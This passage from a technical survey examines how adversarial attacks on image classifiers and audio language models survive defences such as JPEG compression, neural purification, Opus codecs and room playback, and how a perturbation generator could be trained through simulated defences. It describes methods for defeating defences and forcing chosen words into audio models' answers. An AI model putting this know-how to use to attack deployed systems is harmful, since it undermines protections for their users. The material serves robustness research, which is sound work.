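Liu and colleagues tested only the two strongest generators, their own and CGNC, against input transformations. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered their generator's success rate against VGG-16 from 65.2% to 57.9%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the rate fell from 70.6% to 46.0%. The surrogate thus affects robustness as well as transfer, and an attacker who compares surrogates only on undefended models could choose one that does worse against defended models.

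### Iterative attacks that prepare for disturbances

One experiment shows how much the choice of iterative baseline matters. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks with 100 steps and a budget of 16/255. Without a disturbance, most of the attacks succeeded almost every time. The averages below cover VGG-19, ResNet-34 and a vision transformer. The combined disturbance resizes, rotates and tilts the image.

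| Attack | Blur | JPEG, quality 50 | Rotation by 10° | Combined | Time as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6% | 17% | 18% | 0% | 0.025 |
| Momentum | 70% | 77% | 40% | 1% | 0.025 |
| Input diversity | 90% | 84% | 62% | 21% | 0.020 |
| Projected gradient descent with EOT | 89% | 94% | 63% | 26% | 0.461 |
| IGSA | 92% | 96% | 86% | 38% | 0.423 |

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, IGSA, samples 20 small disturbances at each step, uses the surrogate's gradient to make each more damaging to the attack, and then adjusts the perturbation to withstand them.

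Most of the gain under blur and JPEG needs no extra time. Input diversity did about as well as EOT under blur, in less than a twentieth of the time. Plain projected gradient descent is therefore a poor baseline for judging a generator behind a defence. The small differences in the table deserve little weight, because most of the rates for VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test used only 48 images.

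Adversarially trained models remained difficult to fool with targeted attacks. IGSA reached its target class 27.3% of the time on a robust ResNet-50 and 23.9% on a robust vision transformer, while the best of the other attacks reached 18.6% and 11.2%. Untargeted attacks were much easier, and IGSA succeeded on more than 90% of images for both models.

### Purification and realistic compression

Recent results confirm that simple transformations offer little protection against an adaptive attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies models that read images of web pages. JPEG compression and added noise made these models more robust to an attacker unaware of the defences, but an adaptive attack removed most of that robustness.

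Defences that generate realistic detail are harder to break. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG with neural compressors, some of which replace detail lost in compression with plausible invented detail, such as the texture of leaves. Its adaptive attacks used projected gradient descent, usually with ten steps, and computed gradients through either the defence or a U-Net trained to imitate it. The figures are ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under untargeted attack.

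| Defence | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

Greater realism helped at every budget, but no defence kept more than 8% accuracy at 16/255, the budget used in most of the generator experiments. Longer attacks might lower these figures further.

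Räber and colleagues left out diffusion purifiers because testing them at scale required too much computation. They note that an adaptive attack had defeated the original DiffPure, and that the researchers behind the attack tested their improved version of DiffPure only against that same attack.

No published study seems to test a one-pass generator against diffusion purification. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests transfer attacks against five defences, but none of its seven baselines is a one-pass generator. It is unknown whether the broad patterns that generators learn would survive DiffPure better than iterative perturbations would.

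### Compression strips perturbations from sound

Calls, voice messages and streamed music almost always pass through a lossy codec before a model receives them. The codec keeps what people are likely to hear and discards the rest. This is a particular problem for audio attacks, because hiding a perturbation from listeners also makes the codec more likely to discard it.

Processing a recording can remove an adversarial perturbation, and researchers first studied this effect as a defence. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* reports earlier work in which MP3 compression removed perturbations computed on the waveform to attack DeepSpeech. The WaveGuard detector processes each recording and flags it if the transcript changes. A later attack on audio language models failed almost completely when its developers passed the recordings through EnCodec, a neural codec.

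The 2026 paper presents CodecAttack, an iterative attack that changes EnCodec's latents and then decodes them into sound. It prepares for compression with both 2018 techniques. For most of its 1,000 steps, it compresses the sound on every other step with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at a random bitrate between 16 and 128 kilobits per second. The backward pass treats Opus as if it changed nothing.

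After Opus compression at moderate bitrates, CodecAttack got the attacker's chosen words into the model's answer 85.5% of the time on average. A comparison attack that was prepared the same way but changed the sound wave itself never exceeded 26% at any bitrate. CodecAttack also worked after MP3 compression, which it had not been prepared for, with success rates of 74% to 90% in one set of tests.

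Filtering is part of the explanation. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, while the sound-wave attack put more energy into higher frequencies. A traditional telephone codec such as G.711 samples sound 8,000 times per second, so it can't carry anything above 4 kHz and removes that part of a perturbation.

The CodecAttack paper concludes that whether an attack survives compression depends on where it makes its changes rather than how it optimises them, but the results only partly support this. Without simulated compression, the attack's success rate fell to 0% at 32 kilobits per second and below, so at low bitrates it needed simulated compression as well as changes to the latents.

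None of the fast audio attacks uses that combination. FAPG and Semantic Gambit add their perturbations to the sound wave, so a codec would probably weaken them, although disrupting a transcript is easier than forcing chosen words. Bhattacharya and colleagues' generator changes DAC's latents, and CodecAttack also survived compression when it used DAC. But the generator was not trained through compression, so it might fail at low bitrates. CodecAttack is slow, taking 1,000 steps per recording.

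### Playback through air

A room changes a perturbation in a different way. If s is the sound from the loudspeaker, a microphone records approximately

m = h ∗ s + n

where n is background noise, h describes the room's echoes and the equipment, and ∗ means that the recording adds up delayed, weakened copies of the sound.

Suppose an echo arrives five milliseconds after the direct sound at half its amplitude. At 100 Hz, that delay is half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and halves its amplitude. At 200 Hz, the delay is a full cycle, so the echo adds to the direct sound and raises its amplitude by half. The echo therefore changes the relative strengths of the frequencies in a carefully balanced perturbation, and moving the microphone changes them again.

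Iterative attacks have accounted for over-the-air playback since about 2018 by including echoes, loudspeakers, microphones and noise in the optimisation, which is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT). There is less evidence for the fast attacks, mainly Chiquier and colleagues' examples from two rooms and the version of GhostPrefix made for rooms. CodecAttack was tested only digitally, so its survival of Opus compression does not show whether it would survive being played through a loudspeaker.

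### Retraining a generator for a new defence

An attacker using an iterative method can adapt to a new defence immediately. If a defender adds JPEG compression, the attacker includes it in the calculation, and the next perturbation accounts for it. A generator's weights reflect only what it was trained on. M3D needs ten hours of training for each target class, so every new defence could require another ten hours per class, while the defender may need only a minute to change a setting.

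An attacker who can query the defended model may not need to know the defence. *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations* (Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) cites results for an iterative attack that estimates gradients from queries. The attack still succeeded 81% to 90% of the time against three defences, but it needed between 1,784 and 2,120 iterations, about four times the 352 to 649 it needed on three undefended models.

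The obvious reply is to train the generator through simulated defences. With G as the generator and d as a randomly chosen defence, training would minimise

the average over x and d of L(f(d(x + G(x))), t)

where t is the target class. An iterative attack pays for EOT on every image, about 18 times the time of plain projected gradient descent in Zhang and colleagues' test, whereas a generator would pay only during training.

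The compute needed for training depends on the defence. Using one random JPEG setting per step would add little training time. Averaging ten random draws per step would require ten times as many surrogate gradients, raising the total for CAG's CIFAR-10 training from 25 million to about 250 million. At DiffPure's faster speed of 26 seconds per batch, purification would take 72 hours over 10,000 training steps, not counting the time to compute gradients through it. A faster approximation of the defence, like Räber and colleagues' U-Net, might reduce this, as might fine-tuning an existing generator instead of training a new one.

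Simulation covers only the defences the attacker thought of. Even with expectation over transformation (EOT), projected gradient descent succeeded just 26% of the time under Zhang and colleagues' combined disturbance, and they found that EOT helps less when the simulated transformations don't match those applied to the image. A generator would probably have the same weakness, and correcting it would require more training.
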